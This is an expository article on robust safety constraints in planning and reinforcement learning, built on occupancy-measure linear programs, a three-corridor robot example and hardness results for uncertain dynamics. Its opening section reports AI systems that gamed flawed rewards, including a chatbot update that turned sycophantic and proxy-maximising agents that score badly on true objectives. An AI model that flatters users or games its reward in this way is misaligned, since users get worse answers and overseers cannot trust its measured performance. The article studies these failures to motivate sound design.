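# Safety constraints under worst-case reward uncertainty: cutting-plane methods in planning and reinforcement learning

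## Safety constraints when the reward is uncertain

Planning and reinforcement learning are both ways of choosing actions step by step. A planner computes the actions from a model of the world, while a reinforcement learner finds them by trial and error. In both, a reward function scores every action in every situation, and the agent looks for behaviour with a high total score. Where some actions can do harm, designers often add a second score, a safety cost, and require its expected total to stay under a limit. The limit protects people only as well as the cost function describes the harm, and designers seldom know that function exactly. A robust constraint requires the agent's behaviour to stay within the limit under every cost function that the designers cannot rule out.

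### Why designers distrust reward functions

In August 2016, a robot vacuum in Little Rock, Arkansas, scheduled to start at 1:30 in the morning, drove through a mess the family's puppy had left on the living room floor and spread it over the house, according to ABC11's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (2016). The vacuum completed its cleaning cycle, according to a repository of such incidents at Oregon State University, so the run was a success if judged by floor covered.

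Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define a negative side effect as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones. They trace such effects to incomplete models, and they regard some omissions as inevitable whether a person writes the model or a machine learns it. For instance, a self-driving car that minimises travel time should drive fast through puddles unless its cost function penalises soaking pedestrians. In another of their examples, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road, because the cars' models omitted the fact that edging forward startles the birds. A better cost function would prevent the soaking but would not solve the seagull problem, which arose from an incomplete model of how the world responds to the car's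 actions.

A reward learned from people can still be wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, using training that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a later case, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The use of these words then spread to conversations where nobody had selected that personality,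 according to *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026).

Optimisation amplifies small errors in the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an answer, s is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, and α is the share of the signal that is genuine. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with this reward, so an answer with a high s can become more likely even if its q is low. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same danger for hand-crafted objectives. Where the proxy reward far exceeds the true reward, an agent that maximises the proxy may settle on behaviour that scores badly on the true reward. A designer who gives a strong optimiser a single estimate of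 the reward should therefore expect the optimiser to find the places where that estimate is too high.

### From policies to a linear program

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. In the form that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives it, the model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial distribution p₀ over states, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward, here written r(s, a). "Markov" means that the current state and action suffice to determine the distribution of the next state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may randomise, and it may consult the whole history; a stationary policy consults only the current state. The discounted return of a policy is the expected value of

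> r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A separate function, the safety cost c(s, a), measures harm, and its discounted total follows the same formula. Some papers start from a safety reward, which is high when harm is low. The safety cost is the negative of that reward, so a lower bound on the total safety reward is equivalent to an upper bound on the total safety cost, and uncertainty about one function is equivalent to uncertainty about the other. Everything below uses costs for safety and reserves the word "reward" for the task.

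Written in terms of the policy, the return is awkward to optimise, because it multiplies the action probabilities of successive states with one another. A change of variables removes the products. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

> x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ scales the entries so that they sum to 1. The formula above includes this factor, as does *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), but Grand-Clément omits it.

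To see what this does for the cost, take the expected discounted total one step at a time. At step t the expected cost is the sum, over all pairs, of c(s, a) times the probability of being at that pair. Multiplying by γᵗ, adding over all t and collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

> expected discounted total cost = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ c(s, a) x(s, a)

with the sum running over all state-action pairs. The expected cost is linear in x: each entry of x enters once, multiplied by a fixed number. The same holds for the reward.

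Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The time spent in a state has to match the time that flows into it, so for every state s′

> Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

The right-hand side adds the chance of starting in s′ to the discounted arrivals from all pairs (s, a). Summing these flow equations over all states gives total = (1 − γ) + γ · total, so the total is 1. Grand-Clément shows that the flow equations, together with x ≥ 0, describe exactly the occupancy measures that policies can produce, including history-dependent policies. Any solution x gives a stationary policy π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b), with an arbitrary choice in states that the policy never visits. Stationary policies can therefore produce every occupancy measure that history-dependent policies can.

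A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on the expected discounted cost. If D is the limit on the total, let d = (1 − γ)D be the same limit on the scale of x. The planning problem is then:

> maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)
>
> subject to Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d,
>
> the flow equation for every state, and x ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which reliable solvers exist. It has one unknown per state-action pair and one equation per state. The designer must know the transition probabilities. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies the corresponding learning problem, in which the agent knows the transitions but must learn the reward and the costs. The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed it on occasional runs.

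### A robot and three corridors

The running example is a robot that travels repeatedly between two rooms and picks one of three corridors for each trip. Faster corridors give more reward but are busier, so they have a higher safety cost, such as the expected number of near-collisions.

| | Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Corridor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward per trip | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Nominal cost per trip | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

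The nominal cost is the designer's single best estimate. As a Markov decision process, the example has one state and three actions, and the occupancy measure (x₁, x₂, x₃) lists the frequencies with which the robot uses each corridor. The flow equation reduces to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. The limit d is 0.4 per trip, which corresponds to a limit of 4 on the discounted total when γ = 0.9.

The linear program maximizes 10x₁ + 6x₂ + 2x₃ subject to 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≤ 0.4 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. Corridor 1 alone exceeds the limit, so the robot has to combine it with a corridor that has a lower constraint value. Combining it with corridor 3 allows 60% of trips through corridor 1 and earns an average of 6.8. Combining it with corridor 2 allows only a third of trips through corridor 1, but the remaining trips earn 6 each instead of 2, so the average is 10/3 + 4 = 7.33. No three-way mix does better, since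 a linear program with these two constraints has a best solution that uses at most two corridors. The nominal optimum is therefore (1/3, 2/3, 0).

This policy randomises because of the limit. Grand-Clément proves that without a limit, some optimal policy picks one fixed action in each state; here the robot would take corridor 1 every time. He also remarks that randomised policies can be hard to defend to the people who must carry them out, and gives medical treatment as an example.

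Now suppose that the designer underestimated the cost of corridor 2 by 0.1, and its true cost is 0.4. The robot's average cost becomes 0.6/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.467, about 17% over the limit. Because the optimiser was not required to leave a margin, the nominal plan uses the whole allowance of 0.4, so any underestimate of corridor 2 breaks the limit unless a lower cost in corridor 1 offsets it. If the designer is as likely to underestimate corridor 2 as to overestimate it, and the other estimates are right, the "safe" plan is unsafe half the time.

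### The robust constraint

Let U be the uncertainty set, the set of cost functions that the designer cannot rule out. One natural choice is everything within some distance of the nominal cost; Liu and colleagues suggest a ball around a parameter estimated in a simulator, with a radius that reflects how far the truth may lie from it. The robust constraint reads:

> Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d for every c in U.

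The agent must choose a single x without first seeing the true cost, so x must satisfy the constraint under every c in U. Equivalently, the highest cost of x under any c in U must not exceed d.

*Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) treats limits indexed by a continuous set and gives two reasons for wanting such a requirement. First, a designer who wrote the cost function by hand may have got it wrong. Second, even a cost with a plain physical meaning can depend on quantities that nobody can observe in advance. For example, an underwater drone must finish its task on one battery, but its energy use varies with salinity, temperature and current.

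A milder rule would require the robot to respect the limit only on average over the plausible cost functions. Because the total cost is linear in c, its average over these functions equals the total under the average cost function. If the nominal cost is the mean of the designer's beliefs, the milder rule is therefore the same as the nominal constraint, and the robot goes back to (1/3, 2/3, 0).

When U contains a continuum of functions, the robust constraint turns the linear program's single cost inequality into infinitely many, and a solver cannot accept them all. Cutting-plane methods address this by generating only the inequalities that a candidate policy violates.

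### Limits and worst-case objectives

Much of the work on uncertain rewards poses a different problem. It asks for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable reward function in a set R:

> maximise over x the minimum over r in R of Σ r(s, a) x(s, a).

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) define a safe policy this way in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, with R inferred from expert behaviour. Liu and colleagues call this approach reward-robust reinforcement learning and list it separately from constrained reinforcement learning, where costs must stay under thresholds.

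Maximising the worst-case safety reward can lead to a much more cautious policy than the robust constraint requires, as the corridors show. Suppose the designer knows every cost except that of corridor 2, which lies between 0.3 and 0.4. A robot that maximises its worst-case safety reward, and so minimises its worst-case cost, takes corridor 3 on every trip. It incurs a cost of 0.1 and earns 2. A robot that splits its trips evenly between corridors 1 and 3 earns 6 and still satisfies the robust constraint, because its cost is 0.35, which is within the limit, whatever the cost of corridor 2.

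No fixed weight w on the cost lets a single reward r − wc reproduce the limit, even when the designer knows c. For w below 40/3 (about 13.3), the robot always takes corridor 1, at a cost of 0.6. Between 40/3 and 20 it always takes corridor 2, and above 20 it always takes corridor 3. At exactly w = 40/3, all mixes of corridors 1 and 2 earn the same combined reward, including those the limit forbids.

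Liu and colleagues prove that a constrained problem is a special case of a worst-case problem, provided that some policy stays strictly below every limit. An adversary chooses the weight after seeing the policy, and so penalizes any overrun with the largest weight available. They require the adversary's range of weights to include an optimal one. This guarantees the right optimal value, but not a safe policy. In the corridor example, a range containing only 40/3 meets the condition but still allows a policy that takes corridor 1 on every trip. To guarantee a safe policy, the range has to extend beyond the optimal weight, as it does in the large sets they give as an example.

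*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* argues for keeping return and risk separate in safety-critical settings, and the corridor examples support this. A designer can also require both kinds of robustness at once. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) maximises the worst-case reward over a set of models while requiring the constraints to hold for every model in that set. The uncertainty there concerns the decision process itself, including its transitions, which makes the problem much harder than when only the costs are uncertain.

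When the task reward is uncertain as well, the designer needs no second kind of algorithm. Introduce an auxiliary variable t and solve:

> maximise t
>
> subject to t ≤ Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) for every r in R,

along with the flow equations and the safety limit. For any given x, the largest t that the inequalities permit is the worst-case return of x, so pushing t up pushes the worst-case return up. The objective is now the plain variable t, about which nobody is uncertain, and the uncertainty has moved into one more robust constraint. Huang and colleagues write their problem in this way. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) and *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) both treat the step as routine and assume from then on, without loss of generality, that the objective is certain.

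In the corridor example, suppose the reward of corridor 1 could be anything from 8 to 10. The tightest inequality is the one with 8, so the largest t that the nominal plan (1/3, 2/3, 0) allows is 8/3 + 4 = 6.67 instead of 7.33.

The two robust constraints have the same form, and the same algorithm can process both. The solver chooses t, so as long as the rewards in R are bounded, every policy satisfies the inequalities for a low enough t. But the designer fixes d in advance, which can leave no admissible policy. With a limit of 0.05, for example, the robot would have none, since even corridor 3 exceeds that limit, at 0.1.

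## Why uncertain rewards keep planning tractable and uncertain dynamics do not

A robust constraint can contain infinitely many inequalities, but if the designer knows the transition probabilities, each inequality is linear in the occupancy measure x. For one cost function c, the points x with Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d form a half-space. The set of robustly safe occupancy measures is therefore the intersection of the half-spaces for every c in U and the polyhedron defined by the flow equations and x ≥ 0.

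If the cost of corridor 2 in the three-corridor example can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4, each possible value gives one half-space. The half-space for 0.4 lies inside all the others, because x₂ cannot be negative. The nominal plan (1/3, 2/3, 0) falls outside it. The best remaining plan is (0.6, 0, 0.4), which earns 6.8 and avoids corridor 2. A single inequality can rarely replace all the others like this. It cannot when the costs of several corridors can move in opposite directions, because different plans then have different worst cases.

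An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so if two occupancy measures lie in it, every weighted average of them does too. The robot can carry out an average of two plans by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose which one to follow. Because the safe region is convex and the task reward is linear, a safe plan that no small safe change can improve is the best safe plan overall. This problem is a semi-infinite linear program, meaning that it has finitely many unknowns and possibly infinitely many linear constraints.

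Checking a given plan is also manageable. The designer computes the plan's occupancy measure x by solving a system of linear equations, then maximises the linear function Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) over the cost functions c in U. Grand-Clément notes that efficient algorithms exist for this step when U has finitely many flat faces. If U is a list of K cost functions, the planning problem is a linear program with K cost constraints. Many other sets also allow a finite reformulation.

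### Memory, randomisation and the order of moves

Grand-Clément studies the worst-case objective over a set R of rewards. He assumes that R is compact (closed and bounded), so every policy has a worst reward in R. He proves that some stationary policy is optimal. For any policy that depends on the whole history, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, so the two have the same return under every reward in R and therefore the same worst case.

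The argument also holds for the robust constraint, because the stationary policy has the same task reward as the original and the same safety cost under every c in U. A planner who knows the dynamics can therefore ignore policies with memory without reducing the best achievable task reward.

The planner may still need to randomise. Grand-Clément's example has one state and two actions. Under one possible reward function, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0; under the other, these rewards are swapped. An agent that takes action 1 with probability x has a worst-case return of min{x, 1 − x} / (1 − γ). The best choice is x = 1/2, which guarantees a return of 5 when γ = 0.9, while always taking the same action guarantees only 0.

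The best robust policy can also depend on where the agent starts, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process. In another of his examples, only the first step counts (γ = 0), and an unknown number t between 0 and 1 determines the rewards in two states. In state A, action 1 gives 1 − t and action 2 gives −1. In state B, action 1 gives 0 and action 2 gives 2t − 1. An agent that starts in B should always take action 1, because action 2 gives −1 if t = 0. But if a fair coin decides between A and B, a low t that reduces the reward for action 2 in B also raises the reward for action 1 in A. The agent should then take action 1 in A and choose either action with equal probability in B, which guarantees an average reward of 1/4. Always taking action 1 would guarantee only 0.

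This rules out standard dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state regardless of the starting state. The linear program still works because its flow equations include the initial distribution p₀.

The next result concerns the order of moves. Imagine an adversary who picks the reward from R while the agent picks the policy. Whoever moves second knows the other's choice and can do no worse for it, so

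> maxₓ min_r Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ min_r maxₓ Σ r(s, a) x(s, a).

Grand-Clément shows that the two sides are equal when R is convex as well as compact. The sum is linear in x for fixed r and in r for fixed x, and the occupancy measures form a convex compact set, so a standard minimax theorem gives equality.

The two sides can differ when the set of rewards is not convex. In the two-action example, the left side is 1/2 per step, but the right side is 1 because an agent that knows the reward takes the action that yields it. The set becomes convex if we add every blend of the two rewards, in which action 1 yields p and action 2 yields 1 − p. An agent that knows p gets the larger of p and 1 − p, so the adversary can lower the right side to 1/2 by choosing p = 1/2. The left side, where the agent commits first, stays at 1/2 because a fixed policy's return is linear in p and is therefore lowest at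 one of the two original rewards.

The theorem gives the value of the robust plan, but a planner cannot always recover the plan from it. When p = 1/2, every policy earns 1/2, so an ordinary planner given that single reward may return "always take action 1", which earns 0 in the worst case. For safety costs, swapping the minimum and maximum in the same way leads to a test of whether any policy satisfies the robust constraint.

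### Agents that see their rewards

Memory is useless in the two-action example because, as Grand-Clément points out, the histories in the standard definition contain states and actions but no rewards. An agent that sees its rewards can choose at random once, learn from the reward which action is better, and take that action from then on. Its return is 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ), or 9.5 when γ = 0.9, against 5 for the best stationary policy.

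This advantage disappears if R is convex. The adversary can then choose an even mixture of the reward functions, under which both actions always give a reward of 1/2, so the agent has nothing to learn. More generally, Grand-Clément shows that when R is convex and compact, a stationary policy is optimal even among policies that observe realised rewards.

Adding blends of the candidate functions to the set is therefore harmless only if the agent operates without feedback. A robot that counts its near-collisions could work out which of two cost functions is correct. A plan computed against the larger set would still be safe under both functions, but it could be more cautious than this robot needs.

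### What unknown transitions break

All of this depends on the set of occupancy measures being the same for every reward function in the uncertainty set. The flow equations contain the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), so when these are uncertain, a policy has a different occupancy measure under each possible transition model, and the designer no longer has a single x to test.

The total cost is also no longer linear in the uncertain quantity. Suppose a robot passes two junctions in a row, slips at each with the same unknown probability p, and collides only if it slips twice. The collision probability is p². At p = 1/2 it is 1/4, whereas the average of its values at p = 0 and p = 1 is 1/2. Longer journeys bring in higher powers. For a stationary policy, the expected discounted costs from each starting state form the vector

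> (I − γL)⁻¹ c,

where I is the identity matrix, L holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under the policy, and c holds the expected one-step costs. The costs enter this formula linearly, but the transitions enter through a matrix inverse.

Uncertain dynamics also make memory valuable, because an agent always sees which state it reaches. In Grand-Clément's example, an agent moves from a start state to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0, then returns to the start. Under one transition model, action 1 leads to the good state and action 2 to the bad one, and under the other model they are swapped. The best stationary policy picks at random each time and has a worst-case return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. An agent that picks at random once, remembers where it ended up, and from then on chooses the action that leads to the good state gets 4.29. With unknown rewards,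 the designer could remove this advantage by assuming that the agent does not see them, but the designer cannot assume the same about states because the agent needs to know its state to follow a policy.

Under uncertain dynamics, even computing the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm for it is known. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors based on the problem of deciding whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities along the network's links so as to keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible, but the total probability flowing into each point must be 1. The return reaches its lower bound, 1/(1 − γⁿ) for n points, exactly when such a round trip exists. The adversary's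 set of allowed transition probabilities is convex with flat faces, and an uncertain reward would be easy to handle over the same kind of set.

The usual remedy is to assume rectangularity. An uncertainty set for transitions is sa-rectangular if the adversary can choose the next-state probabilities for each state-action pair independently of all other pairs. It is s-rectangular if the choices are independent across states but may be linked across the actions within one state. Under either assumption, the worst case splits into separate small problems, one per pair or per state, and dynamic programming works again.

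An sa-rectangular set makes plans more cautious because it allows each junction its own worst case, even when one unknown quantity, such as the slipperiness of a floor, affects them all. Planning with uncertain rewards does not require this independence assumption, so a designer can keep any links between the rewards of different situations that the evidence supports.

### A trap with two transition models

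Researchers who wanted to avoid rectangularity turned to projected subgradient descent. It starts from some policy, finds the worst-case model for it, shifts the action probabilities slightly in the direction that lowers the cost under that model, and repeats. The method needs only a way of finding the worst-case model, and several papers claimed that it reaches a near-optimal policy for any compact uncertainty set. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, disprove these claims with an example that has only two transition models.

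The example has two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a costly state with a cost of 1 per visit. Under the first model, action 1 takes the agent to state 1 from either ordinary state. Action 2 takes the agent from state 1 to the costly state, but an agent in state 2 stays there. The second model swaps the roles of states 1 and 2. The agent starts in each ordinary state with probability 0.45 and in the costly state with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9.

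An agent that always takes action 1 never enters the costly state after the start, so its total cost is 0.1 under both models. An agent that always takes action 2 enters the costly state once if it starts in the wrong ordinary state, so its total cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505.

However, no small change to the second policy lowers its worst-case cost. Suppose the agent occasionally takes action 1 in state 1. Under the first model, this only delays its visit to the costly state by a step, which lowers the discounted cost of that visit from 0.9 to 0.81. Under the second model, state 1 was harmless before the change, but action 1 now sends the agent towards the costly state at a cost of 0.81, which raises the worst-case cost. The same happens in state 2, and small changes in both states together do not help either. An algorithm that starts at this policy and takes small steps therefore stays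 close to it forever, at about five times the achievable cost.

When the dynamics are known, the agent can always improve a bad policy gradually by blending its occupancy measure with that of a good one. The cost under each function in U changes linearly along the blend, so the worst of these costs is convex. Because this worst cost is lower at the good policy, it starts to fall as soon as the blending begins.

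Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient descent finds near-optimal policies if every policy has exactly one worst-case transition model and the agent has some chance of starting in each state. Problems in which only the costs are uncertain meet the first condition automatically, because they have only one transition model. The guarantee is weak in practice because the number of steps grows with the fourth power of the required accuracy, and the bound also contains the eighteenth power of 1/(1 − γ). Still, it shows that linear programming is not the only way to find near-optimal policies when the dynamics are known.

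A wide class of problems remains tractable. Kitamura and colleagues show that minimising a worst-case cost over a set of cost functions is equivalent to minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure, a family that includes forms of imitation learning and exploration. They also prove that the method works for sa-rectangular transition sets with a single cost function. It is an open question whether it works for s-rectangular sets, although dynamic programming already solves those.

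### Why the combination is hard

Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal stationary policy is NP-hard even when the designer has only a finite list of transition models and knows the cost function exactly, so a better algorithm would not make the general case tractable. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted cost lies between 0 and 10, and the problem is NP-hard for any tolerance below 3.6. Earlier results left open whether the only difficulty was evaluating policies. Here evaluation is easy, because the designer can check a policy against each model in the list, so finding a good policy is itself hard.

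The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of assigning "true" or "false" to variables so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The adversary selects a clause by selecting a transition model. The agent arrives at a state for that clause, moves to the state of one of its three variables, and declares that variable true or false. If the declaration does not satisfy the clause, the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. A stationary policy must treat each variable the same way whichever clause led to it, so it can avoid all cost only if a single assignment satisfies every clause.

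The proof depends on the restriction to stationary policies, because an agent that remembered the clause could always make the declaration that satisfies it. The construction therefore does not show that the problem is hard for agents with memory.

The most important result for safety constraints concerns sa-rectangular transitions, which researchers had regarded as the benign case. Kitamura and colleagues consider a robust constrained problem in which several cost limits must hold under every transition model in the set. They prove that even deciding whether any stationary policy meets all the limits is NP-hard. Their construction gives each clause its own cost function, whose worst-case transition model is the one that leads to that clause, so meeting every limit amounts to satisfying every clause.

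Uncertain transitions and multiple cost functions are each tractable alone. Dynamic programming can handle sa-rectangular transition uncertainty with one cost function, and when the transitions are known, a linear program can handle a hundred cost functions by adding one row for each. The combination is hard because different cost functions can have different worst-case transition models, while the agent has to commit to one policy for all of them. The number of limits in the hardness proof grows with the number of clauses, so the proof does not show that a problem with one or two limits is hard.

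### A withdrawn guarantee

The finding overturned an earlier result by the same first author, Toshinori Kitamura, with different colleagues. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) presented what they called the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for robust constrained problems. It used the auxiliary variable described earlier, in what optimisers call the epigraph form. An outer loop searched for the lowest achievable value y of the task cost. For each y, an inner loop used policy gradients to minimise the larger of the task cost's excess over y and the violation of the safety limits.

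An erratum at the head of the paper states that its main guarantee is incorrect. The proof that the inner loop cannot get stuck replaced a set of gradients with the set of all their weighted averages, which changes the result. To illustrate the error, the erratum supposes that one player chooses y from {−1, 1} and a second player then chooses x between −1 and 1 to maximise xy. The second player always gets 1, but if the first player may also choose 0, the second gets 0. Similarly, in the two-action example above, an agent that knew the reward earned 1 against the two original rewards but 1/2 against their worst weighted average. Adding weighted averages is harmless when the agent chooses first, but the proof needed the agent to choose second.

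Kitamura and colleagues' negative result about the most common alternative still holds. That method adds the safety costs to the task cost with weights called Lagrange multipliers. With known dynamics, the weighted sum is itself an ordinary cost function, so the minimax argument applies. With uncertain dynamics, the transition model that is worst for the task may differ from the one that is worst for safety. Kitamura and colleagues show that even with two transition models, a gradient method applied to the weighted sum can settle at a poor policy because the task and safety gradients cancel.

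### What the 2025 papers still claim

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a deeper problem with multipliers. It gives an example with two states, two actions and one uncertain transition probability, in which the best value that the method of multipliers can certify differs from the true optimum, however well the algorithm performs. The robust constrained method that Wang, Miao and Zou proposed in 2022 assumes that this gap is zero.

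Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm that optimizes the policy directly, without multipliers. They claim that it converges to an approximately optimal policy that meets the limits, under regularity conditions and given a routine that computes worst-case values. When the uncertainty set is small enough, the number of steps matches the best possible for non-robust problems. This restriction is consistent with the hardness proofs, which use transition models that send the agent to entirely different states. For large uncertainty sets and many limits, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal stationary policy in polynomial time on every problem unless P = NP.

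Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, question the focus on stationary policies. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they show that Markovian policies (those that depend only on the current state and step) can be suboptimal even when the transition set is rectangular.

In their example, the agent passes at random through one of two states. One gives a unit of reward and the other a unit of utility, a safety measure whose expected total has to reach 1. Both paths end in the same state, where the agent can collect one more unit of either kind. An agent that remembers its path collects whichever kind it is missing, so it gets one unit of each every time. A Markovian agent can't remember its path, so it has to allow for too few visits to the utility state when it plans for safety, and too few visits to the reward state when it evaluates its reward.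 Its guaranteed reward is at most 1 − ρ, where ρ is the radius of the transition set. The loss vanishes as ρ goes to 0, which agrees with the result that memory doesn't help when the dynamics are known.

They solve this by adding the remaining utility requirement to the state, so the agent can track how much it still has to collect. Their algorithm solves a small linear program at each step, and they claim that the number of samples it needs to come within ε of both the optimum and the limit is proportional to 1/ε². The claim assumes a single limit, a rectangular uncertainty set of known radius, and a simulator that the agent can query from any state.

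The method would need another running total in the state for each added limit, which would multiply the number of states. It also imposes the requirement at every state and remaining budget. This is stricter than requiring it on average from the start, because better outcomes on some paths can no longer offset a bad one on another. The optimality claim is therefore easier to accept for this stricter requirement than for the average one in the problem Ganguly and Ghosh set out to solve.

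## How the shape of the uncertainty set changes the constraint

When the designer knows the transition probabilities, the worst-case cost of a plan is the maximum of a linear function over the uncertainty set U. As the plan's occupancy measure x varies, this maximum defines the support function of U:

> σ(x) = max over c in U of Σ c(s, a) x(s, a)

The robust constraint limits the highest cost of x to d, so its possibly infinite list of inequalities amounts to a single one:

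> σ(x) ≤ d

The maximum exists whenever U is closed and bounded. Without bounds on the costs, σ(x) can be infinite.

The designer needs a formula for σ before a solver can use this inequality. The function is always convex, because it is a maximum of linear functions, but it is rarely linear. The shape of U determines both the formula and the kind of solver the designer needs.

It helps to split each cost function into the nominal cost ĉ and an error e, where e comes from a set E of possible errors. The support function then splits as well:

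> σ(x) = Σ ĉ(s, a) x(s, a) + max over e in E of Σ e(s, a) x(s, a)

The last term is the margin, the amount by which the plan's worst-case cost exceeds its nominal cost. A plan is robustly safe if its nominal cost plus its margin is at most d.

U need not be convex. As in the two-action example, a blend of two functions never gives a plan a higher cost than the worse of the two, so adding every blend to U leaves σ(x) unchanged for every x. The designer can therefore replace any closed and bounded U with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, without making the robot more cautious. This does not hold if the robot observes its costs and adapts to them.

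### Scenarios and boxes

If the uncertainty set is a finite list of K cost functions, the support function is the largest of K numbers, so the problem becomes the linear program with K cost constraints mentioned earlier.

Suppose the corridor robot's designer expects building work in one corridor, does not yet know which, and estimates that the work will add 0.1 to that corridor's cost. The three scenarios are (0.7, 0.3, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.2). In each, the plan's cost exceeds its nominal cost by 0.1 times the share of trips through the affected corridor. The worst case is work in the corridor the robot uses most, so the margin is 0.1 · max(x₁, x₂, x₃).

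A box gives each cost its own range, from ĉ(s, a) − δ(s, a) to ĉ(s, a) + δ(s, a), and allows every combination of values within these ranges. Because the entries of x are never negative, no plan does worse than when every cost is at its upper end:

> σ(x) = Σ (ĉ(s, a) + δ(s, a)) x(s, a)

The same cost function is the worst for every plan, so σ is linear and the robust problem has the same size as the nominal one.

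If all the ranges have the same half-width δ, the margin is δ for every plan, because the entries of x sum to 1. The robust constraint is then the nominal constraint with the limit d − δ. For the corridor robot, a box with δ = 0.1 lowers the limit from 0.4 to 0.3.

### Polytopes

A polytope is a bounded set described by finitely many linear inequalities, U = {c : Ac ≤ b}. It can express links between costs that a box cannot, such as a limit on their sum. The robust constraint for a polytope contains a maximisation over c, which a linear-programming solver cannot accept directly. Linear-programming duality removes the maximisation in four steps, where x · c means Σ c(s, a) x(s, a).

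1. Give each inequality in Ac ≤ b a weight yᵢ ≥ 0, multiply the inequality by its weight, and add up the results. Every c in U then satisfies y · (Ac) ≤ y · b.
2. Choose the weights so that Aᵀy = x. The left-hand side becomes x · c, so y · b is an upper bound on the plan's cost under every c in U.
3. By the duality theorem, the smallest bound of this kind equals the worst-case cost, provided that U is not empty.
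4. The worst-case cost is therefore at most d exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy = x and b · y ≤ d.

Any bound of at most d proves that the plan is safe, so the solver does not have to find the smallest one. The designer can therefore add the weights y to the planning problem as unknowns, and the problem stays linear in x and y together. This adds one unknown for each inequality that describes U and one equation for each state-action pair.

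As an example, suppose the designer treats the three nominal costs as lower bounds and learns from an audit that the true costs add up to at most 1.1. The nominal costs add up to 1.0, so at most 0.1 of extra cost is hidden somewhere. Let y₀ be the weight of the inequality for the sum, and let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the weights of the lower bounds. The condition Aᵀy = x becomes y₀ − yᵢ = xᵢ for each corridor, and the bound is

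> 1.1y₀ − 0.6y₁ − 0.3y₂ − 0.1y₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.1y₀

after replacing each yᵢ by y₀ − xᵢ. No weight may be negative, so y₀ must be at least as large as every xᵢ. The smallest bound sets y₀ equal to the largest of them, and the margin is again 0.1 · max(x₁, x₂, x₃), as it was for the building work.

The margin is also the same if the designer assumes only that the absolute errors add up to at most 0.1. That set also allows for overestimated costs, but lowering a cost never raises a plan's total cost.

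Duality also works for curved sets. Grand-Clément notes that if finitely many convex constraints describe the set, and strong duality (the equality in step 3) still holds, the result is a convex program. For other convex compact sets, he points to primal-dual algorithms, which need only a way to optimise over the set.

### Ellipsoids

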